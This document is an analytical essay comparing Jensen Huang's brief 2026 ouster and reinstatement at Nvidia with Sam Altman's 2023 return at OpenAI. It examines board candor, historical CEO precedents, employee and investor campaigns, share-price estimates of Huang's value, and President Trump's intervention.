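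Neither board can point to new evidence about candor that outsiders could check. The order of events still slightly favors OpenAI. Its review ended more than three months after Altman's return, but new directors who had taken no part in the dispute oversaw it, and he stayed off the board until it was over. An adverse result could still have had consequences for him. At Nvidia, the investigators report to a committee of directors who have already said they are satisfied, and Huang has his seat back. Kahl asks whether those directors could realistically remove him a second time. If they couldn't, he argues, the investigation can no longer change the outcome it was meant to inform.

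The investigation may also be too narrow. It began with the reports of foreign intelligence targeting, and Kahl notes that Nvidia has not said whether it covers the conduct that Jones cited on 17 November. The investigators could work thoroughly and report that nobody compromised any secrets without addressing whether Huang misled the board.

Nvidia's directors did better than OpenAI's old board in one respect, because they met Huang several times before making their final decision. WilmerHale criticized OpenAI's old board for giving Altman no opportunity to respond to its concerns. A fair process has to include that opportunity and some check on what the executive says.

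### Jobs on one side, Hurd, Stonecipher and Easterbrook on the other

Tian, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques write that some founders have earned a second act. Their model is Steve Jobs, whom Apple forced out in 1985 and took back in 1997. Sonnenfeld, who knew him well, says Jobs's time away had changed him. Departures over misconduct or dishonesty, the three write, follow "an altogether different script", in which the executive does not come back. Their examples include the heads of Hewlett-Packard, Boeing and McDonald's.

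Mark Hurd left Hewlett-Packard in August 2010 after the board investigated a contractor's claim that he had sexually harassed her. The board found no breach of HP's harassment policy, but it found inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with her. Both denied that the relationship was sexual. HP's shares fell about 8% on the next trading day, but the board did not reverse its decision. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder and a friend of Hurd's, called Hurd's removal the worst personnel decision since Apple's board forced out Steve Jobs, and hired him a month later.

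Boeing brought Harry Stonecipher out of retirement in 2003 to restore its reputation after a scandal over military contracts. In March 2005 its board asked him to resign over a consensual affair with a Boeing executive, because the affair violated the code of conduct he had come back to restore. His case was mainly about conduct and judgment, and much less about deceiving the board.

Nvidia's directors should have had the McDonald's case in mind. McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in November 2019 over a consensual relationship with an employee. He told the company's investigators that there had been no others, and the board let him leave with tens of millions of dollars in severance and stock. The following summer, an anonymous tip led McDonald's to evidence in his company email account of sexual relationships with three more employees. McDonald's sued him, and in December 2021 he returned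 cash and stock worth about $105 million. The first inquiry had been quick, and the directors had taken his word that there were no other relationships. Nothing shows that Huang is hiding anything comparable, but the case is a good reason for a board to finish an investigation before saying it is satisfied.

The distinction has some weaknesses as a general rule. In 1985 Jobs lost a power struggle with Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, and resigned after losing control of his division. Nobody said he had deceived the board about a private interest, so his return is not a precedent for pardoning someone accused of that. Hurd, Stonecipher and Easterbrook were all hired managers. They may have stayed out because of what they had done, or because they were not founders and few people campaigned to bring them back. These cases can't separate the two explanations, because Jobs was both the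 only founder of the four and the only one who didn't leave over misconduct.

*Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (Henriques, 2026), by the same three Yale writers, was not neutral about Huang either. Written on the day of the earnings call, it argued that Nvidia's strong results proved the company did not need him back, and said he had committed "blatant violations" of the code. Huang has since conceded that he violated the code, so the paper was right about that.

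Under that test, Huang belongs with the chief executives who did not return. He admits the breach, and Nvidia's chair cited both his conduct and his lack of candor. Hurd is the closest match, since he was also accused of concealing a relationship with someone who did business with his company. Like Jobs, Huang founded his company, but he was away for only twelve days. Jobs was away for about twelve years, which may have changed him.

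Altman is harder to place. The Yale piece mentions him in the same paragraph as Jobs, among the chief executives who returned, although his directors fired him for lack of candor, which is supposed to put a chief executive in the other group. He had no more time than Huang to learn anything while he was away, and his employees got him back. But he has admitted no breach of any code, and WilmerHale's lawyers thought his conduct did not require his removal.

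The subject of the alleged deception also matters. Toner and Murati accuse Altman of false statements about safety reviews, which are ordinary company business, and a board arguably needs the truth about those more than about a chief executive's relationships. If they are right, Altman's case is comparable to Hurd's and Easterbrook's, and may be more serious than either. If WilmerHale's summary is complete, he was a founder who fell out with the people above him, roughly as Jobs did in 1985.

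## How employees, investors and markets pressed the boards

Neither Huang nor Altman had the votes to overrule his board. Jayakumar puts Huang's stake at 3.6%, which is consistent with Nvidia's 2024 proxy statement. The statement listed his holding at just under 3.8%, and he has sold shares since. Each share carries one vote, so the other investors could have outvoted him by more than twenty-five to one.

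Both men came back anyway. A board may have every right to dismiss its chief executive and still decide that doing so would hurt the company too much. If a company is worth 100 with him and 92 with a competent replacement, directors who distrust him might well accept the loss of 8. But if half the engineers would follow him out, or suppliers would drop deals they had made with him personally, the company might be worth only 50 without him. The directors would have the same evidence and the same legal power in both cases, but in the second, dismissing him would destroy half the company's value.

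Key-person dependence, the degree to which a company would suffer if one individual left, gives that individual leverage even if he never mentions it. He doesn't have to be especially good at his job, as long as his departure would lead other people to do damage or stop doing something useful.

### OpenAI's staff and the offer from Microsoft

By the evening of Monday 20 November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees had signed the letter to the board. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They wrote that they might resign and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, and that they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated both men. For the new seats they suggested Will Hurd, a former congressman and former OpenAI director, and Bret Taylor, the only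 one of the two to join the board.

Microsoft strengthened the OpenAI employees' threat to resign by offering them jobs. Most threats of mass resignation are weak because the people who sign need an income and have no other job lined up. Nadella had announced the new research group before the letter came out, and the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then said publicly that the jobs would match their pay. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a license to its technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on the Friday of the firing and rose about 2% on the Monday, to a record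 close.

The threat to quit also became more believable as more employees signed. An engineer who left alone would have lost his colleagues and his project. Once nine in ten had signed, both looked likely to move too, and if they left, OpenAI shares would have been worth little to anyone who stayed.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. When the board fired him, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. The price valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The firing put the sale in doubt, so many employees stood to lose life-changing sums if Altman stayed out, whatever they thought of him. This gave them a reason to threaten to leave, but very little reason to follow through, since a mass departure would have destroyed the value of the shares they hoped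 to sell. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

Some of the employees who threatened to leave may have been bluffing. *Business Insider* reported in December 2023 that many had not wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that staff had heard the only possibilities were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. The directors could not easily find out how many people would leave. OpenAI might not have recovered from losing even a third of its researchers.

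These directors did not answer to stockholders, so in principle they were well placed to test whether the employees would really leave. The signatories alleged that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But employees who left for Microsoft would have continued the same work, with largely the same technology, at a company whose directors do answer to stockholders and which the nonprofit did not control. By the board's own standards, that was probably worse than having Altman back, so Microsoft's offer may well have mattered more than the number of signatures.

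### The campaign for Huang

Investors and executives with large stakes in the AI boom led the push to bring Huang back, which began within hours of his resignation, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The most visible part of the campaign was an open letter called "Stand With Jensen". Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the organizers did not give their names but described themselves as current and former employees, partners and shareholders, and said that neither Nvidia nor Huang had endorsed them.

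They asked the board to reinstate Huang while investigators established the facts, unless it could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests. They also wanted the board to disclose the investigation's scope and timetable, let Huang respond before any final decision, and publicly explain its concerns and evidence. These requests are reasonable, apart from reinstatement.

Musk said on 13 November that he was signing. *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement* (Pearl, 2026) lists other prominent names, including Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, Tim Sweeney of Epic Games, YouTube co-founder Steve Chen and Y Combinator head Garry Tan. Kalanick wrote that Huang had "erred, yes" but had done nothing serious enough to separate him from his company, according to *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026), a report in The Straits Times.

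By Sunday 15 November the campaign claimed more than 150,000 signatures. About 7,500 people had registered as current Nvidia employees and more than 80,000 as shareholders. The 7,500 would be 18% of Nvidia's staff of roughly 42,000. TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* later gave a total of 175,000 signatures. By 20 November the number of self-described employees had reached 10,000, or about 24% of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 'employees' seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026).

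Nobody had verified any of this. Pearl notes that the signatories included a "Tim Cruise, Hollywood actor" and someone claiming to be "Xi Jingping", and that the organizers said they were removing fakes and working on a way to confirm who worked at Nvidia. The shareholder figure is also a count of people, and because stockholders vote by share, 80,000 small investors could matter less than one large fund.

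Comments on an internal "suggestion box" are better evidence of what Nvidia's staff wanted. Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes a *Wired* report based on internal correspondence. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) reports that employees left more than 1,600 comments urging Huang's return. Even if every comment came from a different person, that is under 4% of the staff. At least one engineer resigned, citing the lack of transparency about Huang's exit (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang's exit*). Kalanick had promised to call for a walkout by megaphone at headquarters, but the board reinstated Huang before he did so (Constantin, 2026, *Musk, Altman, Ackman and Burry react to Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*).

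For all the likeness that Albergotti noticed, the two letters differ in what the signatories demanded and, above all, in what they threatened.

| | OpenAI letter, 2023 | "Stand With Jensen", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sign | Employees | Anyone |
| Share of staff | More than 90% | 18%, later about 24%, unverified |
| Demand | Reinstatement and a new board | Reinstatement during the investigation, and an explanation |
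| Threat | To leave for Microsoft | None |
| Board's response | Agreed to Altman's return a day later | Refused two days after the count passed 150,000 |

The last row is the best reason to doubt that the letter brought Huang back. Nvidia's directors already knew about the letter when Jones told investors on 17 November that they did not intend to reinstate him. The letter may have weakened them, but something else must have happened in the following six days. Nvidia's staff also could not easily have copied OpenAI's, because no company was offering to hire 42,000 people, and the chip designs, orders and software would have stayed with Nvidia if they had left.

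Large investors pressed the board more quietly. On 13 November Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management wrote to the directors asking for "a deliberate process that avoids any needless rush to replace him". Pearl reads this as asking the board to keep Huang's return possible, which is closer to the text than Constantin's description of it as a request to bring him back. According to the campaign's website, Baker had also signed the other letter, so his own preference was public. Bill Ackman of Pershing Square also accused the board of failing to act in shareholders' interests.

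Some organized opinion supported the board's decision. George (2026) argued in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* that the directors let Huang go because they had finally recognized a national security problem they had neglected, not because they had given in to a mob.

### The share price, day by day

A falling share price puts pressure on directors even if nobody organizes a campaign. It gives stockholders a reason to vote against them or sue, and it cuts the pay of employees who receive part of their wages in stock. Nvidia's directors could follow the company's share price minute by minute. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2023, so the closest measure of the market's judgment was the price in the employee share sale.

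Nvidia's shares were already falling when Huang left. On Thursday 12 November, the day the company announced his resignation, they dropped 13% during trading, bringing the week's loss to about $800 billion (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* (Revell, 2026) puts the low point at about 14%, before the losses narrowed. By Friday, the week's decline had taken around $20 billion off the value of Huang's shares (Nitzberg, *Nvidia stock slide wipes out more than $20B in value*, 2026).

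Nvidia and other AI companies led widespread stock losses on Monday 16 November, according to Newsday's *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026). The same day, the US government issued a rule restricting the rental of American chips to Chinese companies. Trading was steadier on Tuesday morning, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Nvidia and other AI stocks hold steadier following their latest sell-off* (2026).

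That afternoon Nvidia published its results and Jones ruled out Huang's return. Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% on Wednesday although the results had beaten expectations, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell for a fifth straight day (Choe, 2026, *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days*). AI stocks kept falling on Thursday because investors worried that the boom might be over, according to *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (ABC News, 2026).

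Nvidia's shares fell 14% on Friday 20 November and rose 31% on Monday 23 November, when the board reinstated Huang, according to *Washington Post* figures cited in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026) puts Monday's rise at about 30%.

Nvidia fell on Tuesday, losing some of Monday's gain, as the surge in AI stocks faded (Choe, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, 2026). The sell-off in AI stocks deepened on Wednesday, when new data also showed that inflation was still high (Scripps News, *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps*, 2026).

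Nvidia's shares fell 14% on Friday and then rose 31%, which left them almost 13% above Thursday's close (0.86 × 1.31 = 1.127). A 16% rise would have been enough to recover Friday's loss.

Huang's absence alone does not explain Friday's fall. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 4% that day and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, by 5.57%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff* (2026). The Reuters report about Nvidia's accounting came out the same day. By then, Huang had been out for more than a week and the board had already said no.

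### How much was Huang worth?

With some simplifying, Monday's jump can be turned into an estimate of Huang's value to Nvidia. Let *p* be the probability of his return that investors had in mind at Friday's close, and let *J* be the rise when he did return. Before the news, the share price was an average of two values: Nvidia with Huang, weighted by *p*, and Nvidia without him, weighted by 1 − *p*. After the news, the price was just the value with him. Solving for the ratio of the two values gives:

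Value with Huang ÷ value without him = (1 + *J*)(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*(1 + *J*))

If investors had seen no chance of his return, *p* is 0 and the ratio is 1.31, so Nvidia would be worth about 24% less without him. If they had seen a one-in-five chance, the ratio is 1.31 × 0.8 ÷ 0.738, or about 1.42, and Nvidia would be worth 30% less without him. A higher *p* raises the estimate of Huang's value because Friday's price already included some of that value, and the jump measures only the rest.

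Dan Ives's figure of 25% less corresponds to a ratio of 1.33, which fits a 31% jump if *p* was about 5%. That is a respectable match for an analyst's guess, but the estimate moves a lot with the starting point. Someone who thinks Friday was mostly a panic about other things, which Monday's relief reversed, should measure the rise from Thursday's close:

| Chance of return priced in | Ratio, from Friday's close | Ratio, from Thursday's close |
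|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| 40% | 1.65 | 1.23 |

Mowshowitz takes the size of the jump as proof that investors had not expected Huang back, but the jump would also have been 31% if they had thought his return as likely as not and had valued Nvidia at 1.9 times as much with him as without him. The arithmetic rules out only a probability of return above 76%. A low probability is still the sensible assumption, because the board had publicly refused him six days earlier and Mowshowitz himself had predicted that he would stay out.

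The resignation offers a rough check on the ratio. If the 14% fall at the worst point on 12 November was the market's reaction to losing Huang for good, the ratio was about 1.16. That is probably too low, since the shares had been falling all week as his position weakened, and some investors may have expected him back. The 2.9% fall on Wednesday 18 November is harder to interpret. If investors had assumed a ratio of 1.42 and a 20% chance that Huang would return, Jones's refusal alone should have lowered the share price by almost 8%. Good results may have offset some of the effect, or investors may have already thought Huang's return very unlikely, or they may not have believed Jones.

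The biggest problem with all these numbers is that investors were reacting to more than Huang's return. President Trump had said on Sunday evening that he hoped the board would rehire Huang, and on Monday investors also learned that the government had cleared him on national security. Nvidia needs export licenses from that government, and parts of it are investigating the company, so evidence that the president wanted Nvidia to do well was valuable to investors whoever was in charge. Nobody knows how much of the jump came from his support and the general relief. If they account for a 10% gain, the part left for Huang shrinks to 19%. If they account for 20%, it shrinks to 9%.

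Mowshowitz estimates that the whole stock market gained more than $3 trillion that day, so investors revalued much more than one company. That doesn't show how much the president contributed, because other AI companies rely on Nvidia's chips and financial guarantees and would have gained from Huang's return anyway.

Even a perfect estimate would show only how investors valued Nvidia without Huang on 20 November, when the finance chief was interim chief executive, there was no permanent successor and several inquiries were under way. It would not cover the value of Nvidia under a successor who had spent a year preparing for the job.

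### Impossible to fire?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this weakness was deliberate. He says technology leaders and their allies "make themselves impossible to fire by threatening to blow up their companies", a tactic he traces to the fight over OpenAI's board. He says his most important mistake was not understanding how far Huang had "set everything up to collapse like a house of cards without him". He still considers Huang unacceptable as chief executive on security grounds, but concedes that Nvidia may be even more dangerous without him. Josh Marshall made a similar comparison in Talking Points Memo's *Jensen Resurrection Watch* (2026) a few hours before Jones's refusal, likening Altman's return to that of a dictator after a failed coup and asking whether Huang was "too big for corporate governance".

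The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *Management Entrenchment* (1989) that managers can protect their jobs by steering a company into investments that are worth more under them than under anyone else. Stockholders then lose money by replacing such a manager, even with an equally able rival.

Musk wrote on 14 November that many of Huang's deals with suppliers were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that Nvidia would lose some critical ones without him. If he is right, the deals are a clear example of Nvidia's dependence on Huang, because a written contract would have bound the supplier whoever ran the company. But Musk gave no examples, and he buys Nvidia's chips and was campaigning for Huang at the time. Armstrong's description of an organization chart with every arrow pointing to Huang is stronger evidence of that dependence.

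It is much harder to show that Huang intended the dependence as protection. He may have used handshake agreements because they were quick, and kept every decision close to him because he had done so for 33 years. He also had a fortune in Nvidia's shares, so making the company fragile to protect his job would have put his own money at risk. Mowshowitz's main evidence for intent is the collapse in the share price, but the shares would have collapsed just the same if Huang had been careless about succession and his directors had never pressed him on it.

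Threats were more evident at OpenAI than at Nvidia. OpenAI's employees threatened to quit en masse, and Altman made the threat credible by agreeing to join Microsoft. No comparable threat by Huang is public. His reported actions amount to lobbying for a job. He discussed a possible comeback with people close to him, and an ally said he was assembling a crisis team to seek White House support, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by The Straits Times. Kalanick's planned walkout came closer to a threat, but he didn't work at Nvidia, and nobody knows how many employees would have followed him. Musk's warning about suppliers may have been a sincere forecast rather than a threat.

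Huang's supporters would reply that real value was at stake. According to Stuttgarter Nachrichten, the industry argued that he was irreplaceable for Nvidia, the technology industry and the future of AI. An investor who believes a decision will destroy a quarter of a company's value ought to object, and writing to the directors is a proper way to do it. Ackman wrote that "the wisdom of the crowd prevails" when Huang returned.

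This is a good defense of the campaigners, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz, because the loss would be just as real if Huang had engineered it. It matters how much of the loss a planned handover would have prevented. If Nvidia had put its supply deals in writing, named a successor and given that person a year alongside Huang, any value it still lost when he left would be due to his talent. The rest of the loss comes from a dependence on him that the board could have reduced at any time. Directors who had reduced it would have been free to judge his candor on the evidence.

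Neither side has shown how much of the loss came from each cause. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) argued while Huang was out that Nvidia and the rest of the industry might be better off without him, but he returned too soon to test this. The strong results that the Yale writers cited against Huang covered a quarter when he was still running the company.

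## President Trump's part in Huang's return

*Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that President Trump started working for Huang's reinstatement almost as soon as Huang resigned. His public comments were mild at first. A week before the reinstatement, he said that Huang had "learned a big lesson" and that he "would not mind" if Nvidia took him back (CBS News, *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*, 2026). The board ruled out a return that same week, so the president's mild public support alone was evidently not enough to persuade it.

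### The weekend of 21–23 November

The Information, Semafor and Bloomberg each reported part of what happened next, and Parekh (2026) combined their accounts in *AI*. Attorney General Todd Blanche told Trump that the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang, and Trump had Vice President JD Vance tell Nvidia's directors. An unnamed person told Madhani and Rugaber that the White House thought Vance, who had worked in Silicon Valley, had the stature to help directors overcome their reservations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped persuade the board, although Bessent had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before.

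On Sunday evening, Trump posted that he hoped the board would rehire Huang, calling it the "best thing for the Company". According to Mowshowitz, Trump called the directors shortly afterwards. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, reports, citing Semafor's source, that Trump dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. The directors voted unanimously that evening. Trump also spoke to Huang on Sunday night, before the announcement, according to CNBC reporting cited in Political Wire's *Trump Spoke to Nvidia Board About Jensen Huang* (2026).

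Semafor had one anonymous source for the call, but Trump then told CNBC that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", and his communications director said he was "totally involved". Nobody seriously disputes that he intervened, but it is much less clear what he said to the directors. Tangermann (2026), in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them*, writes that Trump scolded them, which is stronger than the Semafor wording that Mollman gives.

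Nvidia's senior managers, including interim chief executive Colette Kress, learned of the decision at the last minute, according to the Bloomberg report that Parekh cites. That is odd if the directors brought Huang back because the business could not run without him, because Kress was running it and would have known better than anyone in Washington whether suppliers were wavering or engineers were leaving. The directors may already have had her reports, and they may have hesitated to ask her whether she should stay in the job. Still, Nvidia's board took advice from the government without consulting its own management, whereas OpenAI's board reversed itself because of what its staff threatened to do.

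### What Trump claimed and what Huang denied

Trump told CNBC on Monday that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them." ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) takes its title from an even blunter remark of his. In the longer transcript published as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), he praised the directors as "very, very reasonable" and said that "some other board would have fought it", with disastrous results. He also said that they had asked for an assurance about national security and that the government had given it. A board has no reason to fight an assurance, so his account implies that he also asked the directors for something.

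In its announcement, the board described all this as "input" on national security and did not mention that anyone in government had asked for Huang's return. Mollman points out that the board also did not identify the officials or say what information they had relied on.

On Tuesday 24 November, Huang brought up with Nvidia's staff a rumor that he was back because the highest levels of government had wanted him back. "That is completely untrue," he said, adding that the board had done its duty. This account comes from Madsen (2026), a Danish article in *Medier* based on reports in *Wired* and the *New York Times*. The English wording of the quotation is from Ferreira (2026), *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return*.

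The claim Huang called untrue was about why he was back. In these reports he did not deny that Trump called the directors, that Vance lobbied them, or that both men wanted him reinstated. According to Madsen, he agreed that Trump loves the company and attributed everything the president had done to affection and admiration for it. The headline of Kronen Zeitung's *Huang über Trump-Prahlerei* (2026) ("Huang on Trump's boasting") presents the denial as a direct answer to Trump, which is a loose account of what Huang reportedly said.

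Trump's and Huang's accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Directors who consider a president's arguments and are convinced by them have done their duty. They would have failed in it if they had voted for Huang because the president wanted him, despite thinking he should stay out. Huang denies that this happened, and Trump has not quite said that it did.

Neither Huang nor Trump is a good witness to how much Trump influenced the board's decision. Huang had resigned from the board, so he had no vote and can only know secondhand what decided it. Trump knows what he told the directors but not how much it counted, and he had good reason to take credit on a day when the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. The directors do know, but they could get into legal trouble if they said they had followed orders.

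### Why Washington's word counted for so much

Nvidia's board could not ignore President Trump's views on who should run the company, as most boards could, partly because of the suspicion that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang through Alice Huang, which both she and Beijing deny. A board can hire lawyers to read emails and interview staff, but it has no access to intercepted messages or informants, so if the government says there is a problem, or declines to rule one out, the directors cannot check.

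Nvidia also depends on the government for export licenses, and under an earlier deal with Trump the government takes 15% of the revenue from sales of older chips to China. Lutnick, whose department handles the licenses, was one of the officials persuading the board. Nobody has reported that he, Vance or Trump mentioned the licenses, but any competent director would have thought of them unprompted.

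It is the government's job to resolve security doubts and the board's job to choose a company's chief executive. Trump did both in a single post, which Parekh quotes. He wrote that the country "needs Jensen's leadership at NVIDIA" and that the government had no reason to believe Huang's return was a security risk. The second statement removes an objection to Huang but gives no reason to prefer him to anyone else. A government that wanted only to clear him could have written to the board's lawyers, set out what it had examined and said nothing more.

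The assurance was also fairly weak as a clearance. Blanche reportedly said that the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang, but a foreign intelligence service can target or exploit someone who has done nothing illegal. On CNBC, Trump said that investigators felt Huang was "exonerated", then added that he didn't know what word to use, and he limited the assurance to "everything we know". Two days later he called a pardon an option, according to Dina (2026), in *‘I made some terrible mistakes’*, though an exonerated man would seem not to need one. By 2 December the department had subpoenaed Nvidia in its chip-smuggling investigation.

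When Trump was asked on CNBC about a report that Alice Huang had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, he replied, "Well, who isn't in contact?" He added that losing Huang's brainpower would be "a far bigger threat". That may be a reasonable judgment, but Trump was comparing two risks, while the board told investors that there was no risk.

The White House had its own reason to prefer a reassuring answer. According to Parekh, The Information reported that officials told Trump in late 2025 that they believed Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that he took no action. If that is right, a finding in November 2026 that the relationship had been dangerous would have raised questions about what he had done since then.

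### The objections and the defense

The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, which usually sides with business, called Trump's intervention at Nvidia state capitalism, a system in which the government steers nominally private companies toward its own ends. According to Parekh's summary, the editorial described the intervention as a political bailout for investors that harmed the rule of law and national security. It concluded, "We're beginning to understand why Mr. Trump so admires Xi Jinping."

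The charge fits Trump's earlier dealings with companies. Madhani and Rugaber note that his administration has taken stakes in Intel, US Steel, Westinghouse and several smaller companies. In August 2025 he demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House and kept his job, and later that month the government agreed to take about a tenth of Intel. Alleged links to China did not prevent Huang's return, though Trump had treated them as a reason for Tan to resign. It is hard to explain both cases except by Trump's opinion of each man. Evidence of an order or a threat would strengthen the editorial's case further, but so far there is none.

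Parekh compares Huang with Jack Ma, who he says stepped back from Alibaba under pressure from Beijing and was later allowed back in. But Ma had already given up Alibaba's chairmanship in 2019. His trouble began in October 2020, when he criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Ma largely disappeared from public view. He later gave up control of Ant, and in February 2025 he sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi and business leaders.

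Beijing brought Ma down and later signaled that he was acceptable again, without giving him his old job. Washington had no known part in Huang's fall and helped return him to the same post within days. Trump used calls and public posts, while China's regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history. The cases are still alike in one way, because other executives will draw conclusions about how much their position depends on the leader's favor. An American founder in trouble with his board now has a new reason to seek the president's support.

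A separate objection is that Trump may have profited from Huang's return. His disclosures show Nvidia holdings of $12.5 million to $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier, according to Madhani and Rugaber. If his accounts still held about that much, Nvidia's 31% jump on the day Huang returned earned him roughly $4 million to $18 million. CNBC had reported a week earlier that the accounts had traded up to $97.5 million in Nvidia as Huang gained access to the White House.

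The White House says that outside managers run the accounts using computer models that copy recognized indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades. Any fund that tracks the big US indexes owns a lot of Nvidia, so this is a decent answer to the suspicion that he picked the stock. Index tracking alone doesn't explain the size of the increase, though. Nvidia's shares rose by only about two-fifths in 2025, so the accounts must have bought much more of the stock. The simpler complaint also remains that, after disclosing the holdings in June, he pressed the board for a decision likely to raise their value. This was probably legal, because the main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts presidents. He would probably have done the same without the shares, since a collapsing market would have hurt him far more politically.

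Trump's defenders can argue that Nvidia's stability is a national interest. The biggest technology companies have spent roughly $800 billion this year on data centers and their equipment, much of it Nvidia's. The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout could reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of the economy. Some economists feared that growth would slow if stocks kept falling. A president who did nothing as they fell would have faced criticism too, and there are precedents for intervening. In 2009 the Obama administration made the departure of General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, a condition of further aid. But the government was GM's lender and set its terms openly.

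This defense is strongest as a case for calming the market, but Trump could have tried to do that without choosing the chief executive. He could have promised that export licensing would continue as before, or said the government would work with whomever the board appointed. He believed that only Huang would do, saying that the country must "protect our geniuses" and that Huang had chips in his brain that nobody else knew about. Trump also worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang. That worry is hard to reconcile with the assurance that Huang was no security risk, and US export controls would have restricted much of the work he could do for a Chinese chipmaker.

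The administration may have wanted more than market stability when it helped choose Nvidia's chief executive. The Information reported that Trump and Vance see Huang as essential to protecting open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and to keeping Anthropic and OpenAI from becoming too powerful (Parekh). CBS News reported in *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) that technology leaders applauded the move, while some lawmakers called it "reckless". The criticism came from both parties.

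### No president called for Altman

No head of government is known to have intervened for Altman in November 2023. Books, sworn testimony and a trial have since covered the five days between his firing and his return in detail, and none has revealed a call from President Biden to OpenAI's directors.

Trump's nearest counterpart in the OpenAI case was Satya Nadella. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and Washington controls Nvidia's exports, so both boards heard from an outsider they could not risk offending. But Nadella's offer of jobs was powerful only because hundreds of employees were ready to follow Altman. Trump's leverage did not depend on Huang in this way, because Nvidia would need export licenses just as badly if the president favored a mediocre executive.

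This weakens the claim that both boards gave way because the man was too valuable to keep out, but doesn't refute it, because Trump acted partly on his own view of Huang's value. In *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026), Trump answers "Probably so" when asked whether Nvidia's slide had influenced him, though he says the long term mattered more. Mowshowitz admits he hadn't expected shares to fall far enough to trigger what traders call the "Trump put", the expectation that the president will step in to rescue a falling market. If Mowshowitz is right, investors' fear of losing Huang helped bring him back partly through the White House, whereas OpenAI's staff had pressured the directors themselves.

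### Would Huang have returned without the call?

Huang probably would have returned without Trump's Sunday call, had everything else stayed the same. The directors had already held a series of meetings with him. If Trump is right that they asked for an assurance about security, they must have been considering a return before they got it, since they would have had no need to ask if they had firmly ruled him out. On that reading, Trump's call helped complete a return that the board was already moving toward.

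The return is harder to imagine without any help from Washington. Directors who reinstated Huang on their own authority, while the espionage question was open and their own investigators were still at work, would have been personally exposed if something damaging came out later. The assurance reduced that risk. Without it, they would more likely have waited for the investigation to finish, though another week like the last one in the market might have changed their minds.

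Some evidence suggests otherwise. Vance was still working on directors' reservations that weekend, and the vote came within hours of the president's call. Kress's late notice also points to a hurried decision, although the directors may simply have feared leaks.

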